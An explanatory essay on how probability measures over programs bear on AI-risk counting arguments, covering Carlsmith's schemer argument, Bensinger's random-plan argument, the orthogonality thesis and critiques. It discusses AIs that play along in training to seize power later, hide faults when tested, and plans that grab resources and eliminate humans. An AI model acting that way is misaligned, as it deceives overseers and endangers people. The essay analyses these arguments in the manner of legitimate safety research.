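# Randomly drawn programs, engineered software and the goals of AI systems

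## What it means to draw a program at random

A computer program is a finite string of symbols. One can therefore list every possible program, put a probability measure on the list (a rule that gives every set of programs a probability) and ask what a randomly drawn program does. People usually expect it to crash, get stuck in a loop or do nothing anyone would want. If that is right, what follows for the programs people run?

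The question matters in AI safety because people also reason about possible minds as if they were drawn at random. Some argue that very few possible minds have goals that suit human beings, so an AI will be dangerous unless something selects a good one. Others reply that people design, test and train software rather than drawing it at random, so it doesn't matter what most possible programs are like. A third view is that design, testing and training all select from some starting measure, which still matters wherever the selection leaves things open. Much of this disagreement arises because people have different measures in mind, often without stating them.

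### Programs, behaviours and halting

A program takes an input and either stops with an output or runs forever. The standard formal model is the Turing machine, an idealised computer that follows a finite table of rules and reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape. Grünwald and Vitányi (2004), in *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity*, tell readers new to the theory to think of a program in C or Java instead, and nothing below depends on the difference.

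Salehi (2023), in *On Chaitin's Heuristic Principle and Halting Probability*, gives two short programs that differ only in the condition that decides whether they halt, or stop. Both print a number n, add 1 to it and repeat. The first repeats while n is below 9, so it halts, but the second repeats while n is above 0, so it never does. Alan Turing proved that no program can decide correctly, for every program and every input, whether the run will halt. Calude and Stay point out in *Most Programs Stop Quickly or Never Halt* that anyone can recognise a halting program by running it for long enough, but a program that is still running might stop at the next step or never.

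The behaviour of a program is the function from inputs to outputs that it computes, which is undefined for any input on which the program never halts. Many programs share the same behaviour, since adding any number of instructions that do nothing changes the program but not what it computes. A property that is common among programs can therefore be rare among behaviours, and vice versa.

### A language with 64 programs

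In a toy language, for example, a register holds a number from 0 to 3, and arithmetic wraps around, so 3 + 1 gives 0 and twice 3 gives 2. The four instructions are add 1, double, set to 0, and do nothing. A program is a list of three instructions, so there are 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 programs, all of which halt. The input is the number in the register at the start, and the output is the number there at the end.

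The program "double, add 1, double" always outputs 2, although no instruction sets the register to a fixed value. Input 0 becomes 0, then 1, then 2. Input 3 becomes 2, then 3, then 2. Inputs 1 and 2 also end at 2. Doubling twice multiplies the input by 4, which always gives 0 modulo 4, so the input doesn't affect the output.

The 64 programs produce these behaviours:

| Outputs for inputs 0, 1, 2, 3 | Number of programs | An example |
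|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | 33 | add 1, double, set to 0 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 8 | double, set to 0, add 1 |
| 2, 2, 2, 2 | 3 | double, add 1, double |
| 0, 1, 2, 3 | 1 | do nothing, three times |
| 1, 2, 3, 0 | 3 | add 1, do nothing, do nothing |
| 2, 3, 0, 1 | 3 | add 1, add 1, do nothing |
| 3, 0, 1, 2 | 1 | add 1, three times |
| 0, 2, 0, 2 | 4 | add 1, add 1, double |
| 1, 3, 1, 3 | 3 | double, add 1, do nothing |
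| 2, 0, 2, 0 | 4 | add 1, double, do nothing |
| 3, 1, 3, 1 | 1 | add 1, double, add 1 |

The top three rows cover the 44 programs that ignore their input. One can count them without running any. A program ignores its input if it contains "set to 0" anywhere, or if it doubles at least twice. Of the 64 programs, 27 avoid "set to 0", so 37 contain it. Of those 27, six double exactly twice and one doubles three times, which gives 37 + 7 = 44.

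The 33 programs that always output 0 include all 16 that end in "set to 0". Another 10 end in "double", and their first two steps always leave a number that doubles to 0. The remaining 7 end in "do nothing", and their first two steps already give 0 every time. No program ending in "add 1" qualifies, because its first two steps would have to give 3 every time, and two steps are too few to do that.

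Each of the four inputs could have any of four outputs, so there are 4^4 = 256 conceivable behaviours, but only 11 occur. Longer programs would add one more, "always 3", and no program of any length computes the other 244.

A little over half of the programs do the same thing, and more than two thirds ignore their input. The share that ignore their input rises to about 99.4 per cent at ten instructions and tends to one as programs get longer. A property is "typical" under a stated measure if the share of programs that have it tends to one as program size grows, so ignoring the input is typical in this language.

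The language matters as much as the measure. Without "set to 0", only 7 of the remaining 27 three-instruction programs, about 26 per cent, ignore their input, although the share still rises slowly towards one as programs get longer. Without "double" as well, no program of any length ignores its input. Calude and Stay describe a similar effect for halting, where the share of programs that halt, in the limit of long programs, depends on how a machine marks the end of its programs.

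### Uniformly over programs of one size

The simplest way to draw a program at random is to give every program of a given size the same probability. This is the uniform measure, which the toy counts above use. Calude and Stay give a small example with a machine that has eight possible 3-bit programs. Two of them halt at the first time step, three have halted by step 8, and six halt eventually, so a randomly chosen 3-bit program halts with probability 6/8. Finding this probability by counting requires a complete record of which programs halt, and nobody can compute such a record for every program size on a general-purpose machine.

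The draw also needs a fixed program size, or at least a maximum, because there are infinitely many programs and equal probabilities for all of them would add up to zero or infinity rather than one. People who want programs of varying size have to choose how the sizes are distributed. *Generation and analysis of lamplighter programs* (2017), a study of programs in a very small language, draws from a single length and mentions an alternative, Boltzmann sampling, which lets the size vary and has a parameter that controls how widely.

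Someone who reports that random code nearly always fails could be counting all strings or only valid programs, and the two failure rates can be very different. Salehi stresses that tossing coins to write a program will likely produce a string that breaks the rules of the language, and that a string that obeys them may well be a program that waits for input. In the toy language every string of instructions is valid, which favors random drawing because no draw fails by breaking the rules.

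### With weight 2^-length

The other common way to draw programs gives a program of n bits the weight 2^-n, which is the chance of getting that exact program by tossing a fair coin once for each bit. Each extra bit halves the weight, so shorter programs get more weight.

Assigning a weight of 2^-n to every string of length n does not give a probability distribution over all strings. There are 2^n strings of length n, so the weights for each length add up to 1, and the total over all lengths is infinite. The mathematician Gregory Chaitin, who made the halting probability famous, described drawing a program at random as putting all possible programs in a bag, shaking it and picking one out with closed eyes. Salehi quotes him as saying that it took him ten years to get the definition right.

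The solution is to require programs to be self-delimiting, meaning that no program is the beginning of another. A machine that reads bits from left to right can then detect where a program ends without an external marker. Salehi, for example, ends every program with the command END and uses it nowhere else. Grünwald and Vitányi illustrate the property with four code words: 0, 10, 110 and 111. The message 0111100 can only be split into 0, 111, 10 and 0. The weights of the four words are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, which sum to 1.

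The weights never add up to more than 1, a result known as Kraft's inequality. Salehi's proof matches each string with the numbers between 0 and 1 whose binary expansion begins with that string. The string 01001 gets the stretch from 9/32 to 10/32, which has length 1/32, or 2^-5. A string of n bits gets a stretch of length 2^-n, which is its weight. If neither of two strings is the beginning of the other, their stretches cannot overlap, because no binary expansion begins with both. Since the stretches do not overlap and all lie between 0 and 1, their total length is at most 1. Without the requirement that no string is the beginning of another, the total can exceed 1, as it does for the strings 0, 1 and 00, whose total weight is 5/4.

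The toy language can be extended to allow programs with any number of instructions, including none. Each instruction is written as a 1 followed by two bits that name it, and END is written as a single 0. A program with k instructions then has 3k + 1 bits. There are 4^k such programs, and their combined probability is 2^-(k+1). The empty program, which returns its input, has probability 1/2, the one-instruction programs together have 1/4, the two-instruction programs together have 1/8, and so on, for a total of 1. Under this length-weighted measure, the probability of drawing a program that ignores its input is 2/9, or 22 per cent, compared with 69 per cent for the uniform draw from three-instruction programs.

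In *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution*, Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter (2016) feed random coin flips to a self-delimiting general-purpose machine and call this a formalisation of a uniform prior over programs. The flips are uniform, but they make shorter programs more likely, so any given 10-bit program is 1,024 times as likely as any given 20-bit one. Two people can therefore both speak of a uniform draw over programs and mean very different probability measures.

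Salehi makes the more basic objection that Chaitin's sum over halting programs is not the probability that a randomly chosen program halts. The weights of all programs in an ordinary language add up to less than 1, because some strings neither begin a program nor extend one, so the weights need rescaling before they form a probability measure on programs. He grants that the unscaled sum is the probability that an endless sequence of coin tosses begins with a halting program. For most purposes the rescaling makes little difference, because it multiplies every weight by the same constant.

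A claim about what "a random program" does has no definite meaning until the probability measure is specified. Programs can be weighted by 2^-length, but weights of 3^-length or a Poisson distribution would also do, and each choice gives its own halting probability. If all strings are numbered from 1 and string n gets weight 2^-n, a draw is twice as likely to produce an odd-numbered string as an even-numbered one. If all the weight is on a single program that halts, a random program is certain to halt.

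### Uniformly over behaviours

One can also draw a behaviour directly instead of a program, with every function from inputs to outputs equally likely. In the toy setting, only 4 of the 256 behaviours ignore the input, so the probability of drawing one is 1.6 per cent, compared with 69 per cent under the uniform measure over three-instruction programs. The probability of "always 0" falls from 33 in 64 to 1 in 256.

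The "no free lunch" theorems in the theory of search, which Everitt and colleagues set out to get around, use this measure. They show that no search method beats blind guessing when performance is averaged uniformly over all functions. A plausible reason is that almost all functions are patternless, since there are too few short descriptions to cover them. Grünwald and Vitányi show that at most a fraction 2^(m-n) of all n-bit strings have a description of m bits or fewer, so at most one string in 1,024 can be shortened by ten bits or more. A table of a function's outputs is also a string of bits, so a uniform draw over behaviours nearly always yields a lookup table that no program much shorter than the table can reproduce.

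This is a doubtful picture of "possible software". Someone has to write a program down, or a machine has to store it, and patternless behaviour on even a modest number of inputs would need a program about as long as the full list of its answers. Everitt and colleagues argue on similar grounds that if a computer program generated the function, it is more natural to put the measure on programs.

### By random neural-network weights

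A neural network is a function with a large number of adjustable numbers, called weights. Drawing the weights of a fixed architecture from some simple distribution produces a randomly drawn behaviour. In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) named the map from each setting of the weights to the function the network computes the parameter-function map. Like the map from programs to behaviours, it is many-to-one, with weights in place of program text.

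They measured it on a small network with seven yes-or-no inputs, two hidden layers of 40 units each and one yes-or-no output. Seven such inputs make 128 cases, so there are 2^128 possible functions, about 3 × 10^38, and the network can express almost all of them. The researchers drew up to 10^10 settings of the weights and counted how often each function came up. Some functions came up over and over, whereas a uniform draw over behaviours would be expected never to produce the same function twice. A simple formula fitted the frequencies. By that formula, the most common function should turn up about once in 89 draws, and the probabilities span an estimated 39 orders of magnitude. Because 10^10 draws can directly reveal only about ten of those orders of magnitude, the rest are extrapolated from the fitted curve.

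The distribution of the weights made little difference. Valle Pérez and colleagues tried Gaussian (bell-curve) and uniform weights at several spreads and got nearly the same curve each time. *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* (2019) also reports almost indistinguishable plots for Gaussian and uniform weights in the perceptron, a network with no hidden layer. This insensitivity has limits. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) proves that in the fully chaotic limit, an extreme regime in which networks scramble their inputs, random weights give every function the same probability.

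Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, studied Pythia 31M, a small trained language model. They estimated the chance of getting a network that behaves almost exactly like it by drawing weights from the distribution that sets them before training. The result was 1 in 10^360,000,000, which they compare to correctly guessing one particular atom in the observable universe 4.5 million times in a row. The method tends to underestimate, so the true chance may be larger, though still tiny. They didn't use plain volume in the space of weights because some weights have no effect on any output that the test data can reveal. One can change those weights without limit, so the region of equivalent networks has infinite volume.

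### Existence, proportion and probability

With these measures, we can distinguish three claims that people often confuse: that a program with property P exists, that most programs have P, and that the program we will get probably has P.

The toy program "add 1, add 1, add 1" is enough to prove the existence claim, so that claim needs no measure over programs. A proportion depends on the measure. For example, the share of programs that ignore their input was 69, 22 or 1.6 per cent, depending on how the programs were drawn. The last claim is about the actual process that will produce the program, and a proportion is evidence about that process only to the extent that it resembles the draw.

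The proportion of possible programs with some property is sometimes the probability that a given program has it. If someone picks three instructions by rolling a four-sided die, the program will ignore its input with probability 44/64, because 44 of the 64 possible programs do. Someone who knows the language and needs a program that adds 3 will almost certainly write "add 1" three times, even though that program has probability 1/64 under the uniform measure. In an intermediate case, someone draws programs at random and then tests them. The probability then depends on the proportion with the property among the programs that pass.

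Pythia 31M shows the same thing on a larger scale. Its share of the weight space is practically zero, but it exists because people trained it. That share covers only networks that behave almost exactly like this particular model, and the share that can produce passable English in other ways must be larger. Still, nobody would have found any of these networks by drawing weights at random.

People confuse claims about most possible programs with claims about particular programs, in both directions. Even if most possible programs crash, whether next month's release of a word processor will crash depends on the programmers and on how well they tested it. Nor does the fact that the word processor works show that working programs are common. Three claims about AI are even easier to confuse: that an AI with goals hostile to people is possible, that most possible AIs have such goals, and that the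 AI a laboratory trains next year will probably have them. A person can consistently accept the first claim and reject the third, and anyone who infers the third from the second has to explain how training affects the odds.

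## The argument that most possible minds and plans are dangerous

Several writers argue that AI will be dangerous by default because most of the minds or plans that people could end up with would be bad for them. This is a counting argument, an inference from "there are more ways to be X than Y" to "X is more likely". The more careful writers consider only AIs or plans that work, and claim that most of these are dangerous. They don't assume that anyone will pick an AI at random.

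### Minds of a trillion bits

A measure over programs applies to minds only if minds are programs. Yampolskiy (2014) openly assumes that all minds are software in *The Universe of Minds*. Eliezer Yudkowsky had already written the best-known essay on the subject. He co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which warns that advanced AI could kill everyone.

In *The Design Space of Minds-In-General*, Yudkowsky (2008) objects to asking what AIs will be like. Humans resemble one another because they share a brain architecture, but "AI" covers almost every other kind of mind, much like a word for everything that isn't a duck. On his map of possible minds, all humans fit into a tiny dot. A larger region around it contains minds that may be much smarter than ours but that we would still recognise as people. Beyond that is a region for whatever those minds might grow into, and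 then all other possible minds.

He then considers only the minds that can be specified in a trillion bits or less. He reckons that a claim that all of these minds do something has 2 to the trillionth power chances to be false, and a claim that at least one of them does it has as many chances to be true. He advises against saying that all minds do something or that no minds do.

Nearly all of this is about existence. A single exception refutes a claim about all minds, however rare the exception is, so no measure is needed. But the huge number of possibilities doesn't prove that an exception exists. The toy language with four instructions has 4^1,000,000 programs that are a million instructions long, and they compute only 12 different behaviours. Yudkowsky claims that for almost any consistent property you can imagine, some possible mind has it. This is plausible mainly because general-purpose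 languages can express so much more than the toy language can.

The tiny dot represents a claim about proportion, which requires a measure that the drawing of nested shapes doesn't provide. One candidate is the uniform measure over trillion-bit strings. If specifying a human-like mind required a thousand particular bits to be set correctly, at most 1 string in 10^301 would specify one. Human-like minds could make up a much larger share of the strings that specify minds, because minds of every kind might need many of the same bits.

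In this essay, Yudkowsky wants people to ask what a particular mind will do given how it is built. He does not claim that most minds are hostile. His advice counts against saying that all AIs will be dangerous, since that is also a claim about all minds.

### Intelligence with almost any goal

The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed the orthogonality thesis in 2012. It holds that more or less any level of intelligence could be combined with more or less any final goal, meaning something an agent wants for its own sake. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong defends a restricted version, in which highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goal that is simple enough to use and doesn't refer to the agent's own intelligence. He adds these restrictions because an agent that needed twenty years to check what its goal was couldn't function, and one that wanted above all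 to be less efficient wouldn't stay intelligent for long.

Armstrong mostly argues by describing how to build such agents. The easiest case is an AI with a utility function, a separate component that scores outcomes. Its planning works the same way whatever the scores are, so the builders can replace one utility function with another. For AIs without such a component, he points to the enormous range of goals that humans have had and suggests ways to extend it.

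One of these uses an "oracle", a superintelligent system that only answers questions, connected to a human-level AI with the desired goal. The AI asks the oracle what would follow from each possible action and picks the one that best serves its goal, so the pair behaves like a superintelligence with that goal. Anyone who denies the thesis has to say that, for some goals, no such trick would ever work. They also have to say that a highly motivated human society with a million years and vast resources would fail to design an efficient AI with one of those goals.

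These arguments don't depend on a measure, and they support the possibility of a benevolent superintelligence as much as a hostile one. Armstrong expects a specific team to build the first AIs by specific methods, probably aiming at a narrow target in the space of goals. He thinks the thesis matters to the designers mainly as a warning that intelligence won't guarantee good goals, so they will have to work to instill them.

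Others make a stronger claim about a superintelligence with a randomly generated utility function. In the critical essay *Counting Arguments and AI*, Gyges quotes an account of the thesis which says that such an AI would do nothing people find worthwhile, because it would be unlikely to hit by accident on a preference for a diverse civilisation of beings with interesting lives. This is probably true under any measure that spreads its probability widely over detailed goals. But the claim applies to the AIs that people build only if their goals come from a similar random draw.

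### A random plan that works

Rob Bensinger applied the idea to plans in a 2023 MIRI essay, *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*. He thinks the danger lies in plans themselves, and that it is a mistake to locate it in something murky about agency or self-awareness. He defines a plan as a sequence of actions, including thoughts and written output, that pushes the world into some state that is hard to reach.

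In Bensinger's thought experiment, someone draws a plan at random from all those that can be written in some existing formal language, with the plans weighted by length. We know only that carrying out the plan would achieve some superhumanly ambitious technological goal, such as inventing fast whole-brain emulation, which is software that reproduces the workings of a human brain at high speed. He claims that pressing a button to carry out the plan would very probably kill everyone.

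Conditioning a measure means restricting it to the cases that meet some requirement and rescaling it, and this draw is already conditioned on success. If "weighted by length" means a weight of 2^-length, then the probability that the plan kills everyone is

(total weight of the plans that succeed and kill everyone) ÷ (total weight of all the plans that succeed).

Bensinger leaves plans that fail out of both totals, so it is no objection to his argument that nearly all strings are gibberish that would achieve nothing if carried out.

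Bensinger expects the remaining plans to be lethal because of what the task requires. Inventing fast brain emulation is so hard that succeeding usually means acquiring enough knowledge and technology to do many other dangerous things. A plan is also more likely to succeed if it includes gathering as many resources as possible and eliminating potential threats. These two strategies are called "convergent instrumental strategies" because they help with almost any goal, and some researchers have tried to prove theorems about them for randomly drawn goals. Human bodies are resources, as are the food, water, air and sunlight that people need. People are also a threat, since they could build a rival superintelligence. Bensinger accepts that some successful plans are safe, but he thinks the vast majority are not.

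He doesn't estimate either total, and the weighting by length partly weakens his argument. If the steps for seizing resources and removing threats take 20 more bits to write, they cut a plan's weight by a factor of 2^20, or about a million. When a plan's success is uncertain, conditioning on success multiplies the plan's weight by its chance of success. The longer plan therefore outweighs the same plan without those steps only if the steps make success more than a million times as likely.

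Lethal plans could dominate if the goal is so hard that the plain version almost never works. They could also dominate because there are many more of them, or because the shortest successful plans are of the type "build a powerful optimiser and give it this goal", which may lead to seizing resources even if the plan doesn't mention it. So Bensinger could be right, but the difficulty of the goal isn't enough to show that he is.

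He also has to connect the random plan to real AI. He expects current machine learning to lead to systems that, in the respects he cares about, resemble randomly sampled plans more closely than the plans of a civilisation of people as brilliant as the mathematician John von Neumann. In a footnote he concedes that neither is a particularly good approximation of machine-learning systems. He argues that people feel safe about plans because the ones they know are weak or come from human brains, which all share complicated machinery. AI systems lack that machinery, he says, and won't stay weak forever.

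Bensinger also isn't reassured that AI systems learn from human writing. A system doesn't have to be a cloud to model clouds well, and he thinks that most ways of imitating humans successfully would involve an alien process that is good at imitation. This is a second counting argument, about systems that imitate people well, and he doesn't state a measure for it either.

Bensinger uses the random draw to illustrate what people get if they select plans only for success. To get a safe plan, they would also have to select for safety, which he says would take machinery that draws from a much narrower range of plans that are still powerful enough to be useful. He doesn't consider this impossible. He also denies that the number of ways to fail is enough to rule out success, since NASA often launches rockets successfully even though many things have to go right at once.

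The essay also contains a much cruder argument from Yudkowsky, which he offers as an intuition pump and says isn't fully valid. He suggests that the less we trust any argument about the future, the more we should expect the Solar System to end up in a random configuration, and almost no such configurations contain humans. This relies on the indifference principle, which assigns possibilities equal probability when nothing is known to favour one. The same reasoning would imply that humanity will be gone by tomorrow. We reject that conclusion because we know a good deal about how the Solar System changes from one day to the next.

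### Goals that would produce good behaviour in training

In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) considers AIs that do well in training and asks why they do. He calls an AI a schemer if it performs well in training to gain power later, for itself or for other AIs. He assumes that the AI pursues goals coherently and understands the process training it. That process is stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which adjusts a network's weights in many small steps to improve its performance.

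Carlsmith gives the example of an AI that gets a reward for collecting gold coins during an episode, roughly the stretch of time over which training pushes it to do well. The AI might collect them because it wants gold coins in that episode, because it wants something closely correlated with them, or because it wants the reward itself. These goals are all fairly specific. A schemer, however, could want as many paperclips as possible over all time, or staples, or happiness. If doing well in training is a good way to gain power, an AI with any of these goals has a reason to collect the coins. Carlsmith concludes that there are, in this sense, more schemers than non-schemers that do well in training, so we should expect SGD to select a schemer, other things equal.

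Carlsmith contrasts this with the simpler worry that good goals are a narrow target. He says that worry ignores how powerful selection is, and compares it to arguing that cars must be very difficult to build because most arrangements of car parts aren't cars. The argument about schemers starts from the premise that training will find an AI that gets high reward, but this doesn't rule out schemers, because they get high reward too.

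In a footnote, Carlsmith admits that the space of possible goals is not well defined and seems to be infinite, so it needs a measure and "count" is only a loose approximation. He adds that a real computer can hold only finitely many settings of a network's weights, which would allow a literal count. However, that would count weight settings, while his argument is about the number of goals. As with programs and behaviours, one goal might correspond to vastly more weight settings than another, and a million rare goals could together correspond to fewer settings than one common goal.

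#### The strict version

The strict counting argument goes directly from "more schemers than non-schemers do well in training" to "SGD probably selects a schemer". Carlsmith says he doesn't yet see how to make sense of this inference. The most natural reading is that SGD is equally likely to select any individual model that gets high reward. But schemers and non-schemers differ in ways that might affect which one SGD selects.

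He compares this to guessing where someone called Bob went for dinner. Suppose there are ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one and nobody knows which food Bob prefers. The odds that he ate Chinese are ten to one if every restaurant is equally likely, but even if every cuisine is equally likely. Both answers apply the indifference principle, one to restaurants and the other to cuisines. If Bob prefers Mexican food, the number of Chinese restaurants may not matter.

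Even if schemer-like goals vastly outnumber other goals, their majority might not be hard to overcome in training. Carlsmith imagines 2^100 schemer-like goals for every other goal, so that a goal drawn uniformly at random would almost always be schemer-like. If a step of gradient descent can at least halve the number of remaining goals, 100 steps are enough to offset that ratio. As he understands it, training a model with more than a trillion weights might take more than a million steps.

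But the 100 steps have to work against schemers in particular. If schemers and non-schemers do equally well, selecting for good performance eliminates neither. Carlsmith's main hope is that schemers do slightly worse because they have to work out that they should play along. In a rough calculation, he supposes that this reasoning takes 10 of 10,000 steps, or 0.1 per cent of the computation, and he warns that noise could hide such a small difference.

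#### The hazy version

Carlsmith says he is actually moved by a less precise argument, which he calls the hazy counting argument and describes as unprincipled and informal. He reasons that there seem to be many ways for a model to be a schemer and still get high reward, so without a strong explanation of why training won't select one, the possibility deserves substantive weight.

Carlsmith still gives scheming more weight than some other possibilities, partly because so many different goals would lead to it. An AI could in principle do well in training because it wants the laboratory's staff to get raises, but he wouldn't give that possibility significant weight just because nobody has ruled it out. He also wonders whether scheming seems plausible to him partly because the people around him take it seriously.

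In a later reply, Carlsmith says that in his preferred version of the argument he tries to stay fairly agnostic about SGD's inductive biases, its tendencies to favour some solutions over others that fit the training equally well. He contrasts this version with arguments that start from a particular bias, such as a preference for simple goals, and try to show that this bias favours schemers.

Carlsmith thinks that some form of counting argument underlies a fairly large part of the case for expecting schemers. He doesn't rely on the strict version, and he says the hazy version moves him "somewhat", more towards agnosticism than conviction. He puts the overall probability of scheming at about 25 per cent, which he calls a number from his gut. This estimate is for a coherently goal-directed and situationally aware model that is somewhat better than human and that developers train by standard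 methods on long, varied, real-world tasks. The counting argument also depends on scheming being a good strategy for gaining power. If training would change a schemer's goals anyway, for instance, far fewer goals would give an AI a reason to scheme.

### The 2025 book

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. *IABIED Book Review* reproduces their central claim that everyone on Earth will die if anyone builds an artificial superintelligence with anything like current techniques and understanding.

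Yudkowsky and Soares call the chapter on what AIs will want "You Don't Get What You Train For". The online supplement, *Resources for Chapter 4*, lists some of the questions it covers, such as why an AI trained to be helpful would want the wrong things, why training wouldn't remove those wants, and how gradient descent differs from natural selection. They answer, in outline, that training acts on what an AI does, and many different sets of wants can produce the same behavior. They expect the result to be a tangle of strange drives that happened to produce good performance.

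The main comparison in this argument is between AI training and natural selection. Natural selection favoured people who survived and left descendants, and those people came to like sweet food so much that their descendants invented sweeteners with no calories. Training leaves an AI's goals underdetermined in the sense that they may similarly fit the training but diverge from its developers' intentions once the AI has new options.

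*Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, another part of the supplement, also argues that an AI could share many human desires and still cause a catastrophe because it lacked a crucial one. Its example is a superintelligence that has every human value except a preference for novelty, so it repeats the same "best" day forever. The text treats this outcome as unlikely, because engineers who could get that close could almost surely keep the AI from acting until they had finished.

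If an acceptable future depended on thirty separate preferences, for example, and training instilled each with a probability of 90 per cent, the chance of getting all thirty would be about 4 per cent. This result does not depend on minds being drawn at random, but it does assume that training succeeds or fails on each preference independently. That assumption may be wrong, since an AI that learned a general concept of human values might get most of the preferences right together.

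The danger also depends on how much control the AI has. Carlsmith's *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, which criticises one of the book's central arguments, describes a path on which people keep enough control over AIs' motivations and options that they can use the AIs' work to make the next generation safe. An AI under that kind of control could do useful work without sharing every human value.

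Gyges reads the book as making a counting argument and quotes its line about how a superintelligence would regard people: "We would not be its favorite things, among all things it could create." If there were a million such things, each equally likely to be the favourite, people would have a one-in-a-million chance of coming first. But training might make preferences about people, whether good or bad for us, much more likely than preferences about most other things. We can't work out how strong this effect is from the number of things an AI could create.

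Gyges also quotes a claim, from writers who rely heavily on the orthogonality thesis, that a mature AI's preferences are "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own, no matter how it was trained". According to Gyges, this only makes sense if one compares the sizes of two spaces and imagines something like a random draw. But the claim could also rest on evidence that selection reliably produces agents whose wants later diverge from what it selected for. Natural selection is evidence of this kind, although it is a single case and differs from gradient descent.

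If many goals fit an AI's training, nobody can be sure that it has a good one. To conclude that it almost certainly has a bad one, Yudkowsky and Soares also need a claim about how probable each of those goals is, given how training works. The book's argument doesn't need the AI to be a random draw from all possible minds.

### The premise about the measure in each version

| Version | What it has to assume about the measure |
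|---|---|
| Yudkowsky in 2008: some mind has almost any consistent property | Nothing. His picture of humans as a tiny dot does need a measure under which human-like minds have a very small share. |
| Armstrong: intelligent agents can have almost any final goal | Nothing. It is enough that such agents are possible. |
| The random utility function that Gyges quotes | The measure spreads probability widely over detailed goals, and real AIs get their goals from something like a draw from it. |
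| Bensinger: a random plan that succeeds is lethal | Lethal plans have nearly all the length-weighted probability among plans that succeed, and AI systems resemble this draw more than they resemble human planners in the ways that matter. |
| Carlsmith's strict counting argument | Training is about equally likely to produce any individual model that gets high reward, and most of those models are schemers. |
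| Carlsmith's hazy counting argument | No exact measure, but a class that many different goals lead to deserves substantial probability unless there is a strong reason to think training avoids it. |
| Yudkowsky and Soares in 2025: superintelligence kills everyone | Goals that would let humanity survive have almost no probability among the goals that current training methods would actually produce. |

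## The argument that random draws say nothing about selected software

Some critics think the counting arguments fail simply because nobody makes software by drawing programs at random. This objection works against some of these arguments, but it doesn't establish what the selected program will do.

### Do most programs crash?

In spring 2011, Geoff Anders tried to persuade two undergraduate classes that an artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI with abilities as broad as a person's, would soon wipe out humanity. He reports in *AGI threat persuasion study* (2011) that after three sessions the students expected AGI to have a larger and worse impact than they had at the start.

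His study includes an "AGI Apocalypse Argument", whose premise is that almost any goal would be catastrophic for people if an AGI pursued it with an overwhelmingly large effect on the world. The conclusion is that an AGI with almost any goal would cause a catastrophe, and that this will happen soon if people invent an AGI soon.

Readers criticized this argument on LessWrong, an online forum that has long discussed AI risk, in the thread *Students asked to defend AGI danger update in favor of AGI riskiness*. One commenter objected that the same reasoning would prove that computer programs will crash, since almost any program crashes. Another said it would prove that books are gibberish, since almost any string of characters is. To repair the argument about books, one would have to add that they are very hard to write and that a naive first attempt will almost certainly fail. The second commenter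 thought a similar premise about AGI existed but that the study had left it out.

Someone then accepted the comparison and said that programs do crash. The reply was that a randomly chosen program tells you very little about how real programs behave, because real programs are typically selected by intelligent agents. Someone else insisted that most programs do crash, and that people rarely notice because programmers test and modify their programs until the crashes stop, and only then show them to anyone.

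Both claims can be right, because the one about random choice concerns all possible programs and the one about debugging concerns the drafts that programmers write. Many drafts fail when someone first runs them, but unlike a random string, a failed draft may need only one misspelled name corrected. So debugging is no reason to think that we can learn about real software from random draws. It does show that reliable software requires testing as well as intelligent authors.

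Later in the thread, a commenter reasoned that most possible states of the world contain no humans, so achieving most goals would mean human extinction. The commenter asked whether the critic really thought that most AGIs wouldn't cause it. The critic replied that a fraction of an infinite set makes little sense without a specified enumeration, or order for listing its members. The critic did not mean to deny that most superintelligent programs would be deadly if they were listed in lexicographic order of their source code.

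The remark about enumeration is correct. If the whole numbers are listed as 1, 3, 2, 5, 7, 4 and so on, with two odd numbers before each even one, the share of odd numbers tends to two thirds instead of the half it tends to in the usual order. A list in plain lexicographic (dictionary) order never reaches b, because a, aa, aaa and all longer strings of a's come first. Listing shorter programs first avoids this, and the share among all programs up to some size is then the share under the uniform measure. The critic could accept that most superintelligent programs are deadly under that measure and still think that fact irrelevant, since nobody will choose an AI from the list.

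### Debugging something dangerous

The commenter who brought up debugging added that debugging a self-modifying AI would be a lot harder. The critic called this a completely different argument that needed its own evidence. Automated testing and programming languages were improving, and the critic knew of no evidence that real programs were becoming more prone to crash.

Another commenter supplied the missing argument, which was that the first time anyone runs a "seed AI", a program that can improve itself into a superintelligence, it will try to take over the world, so nobody will get the chance to debug it. The critic expected that by then people would have better test harnesses, which are controlled setups for running a program and watching what it does. Someone else thought that the first seed AI would almost certainly crash, and that people would build many feeble ones before a dangerous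 one. Someone replied that if the code is that buggy, it is absurdly unlikely that the first version whose intelligence works at all will also be friendly.

A commenter in the thread suggested looking at how often engineers kill people the first time they build something. Cars, ships and bridges do kill people, but the commenter thought that surprises such as the Titanic and the Tacoma Narrows bridge made up a small fraction of the risk. This evidence bears on selected software much more directly than any count of possible programs. Its weakness is that shipbuilders survived the Titanic and could learn from it, while the people worried about seed AI think we would not survive a comparable accident.

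Developers reached today's AI through a long series of weaker systems, so the prediction that feeble AIs would come first has held up better than the idea of a single seed program. Testing the weak systems helps with a strong one only if its faults show up in tests. A crash is easy to see because the program stops, but an AI that behaved well because it knew it was being tested would not reveal its fault. One can worry about this and still agree that the share of possible programs that crash is irrelevant.

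### A parody about overfitting

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope developed the objection for neural networks in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, a 2024 essay on the AI Optimists blog. They mainly criticize Carlsmith's strict counting argument, that training will probably produce a schemer because more schemers than non-schemers get high reward.

They argue that the same reasoning would predict overfitting, where a network fits its training examples but does badly on new ones. A network that generalises has to compute a fairly specific function, whereas one that overfits can do almost anything on new examples. In this sense more networks overfit than generalise, so training should produce one that overfits. But trained networks almost always learn patterns that carry over to new data, at least imperfectly, so the reasoning must be wrong somewhere.

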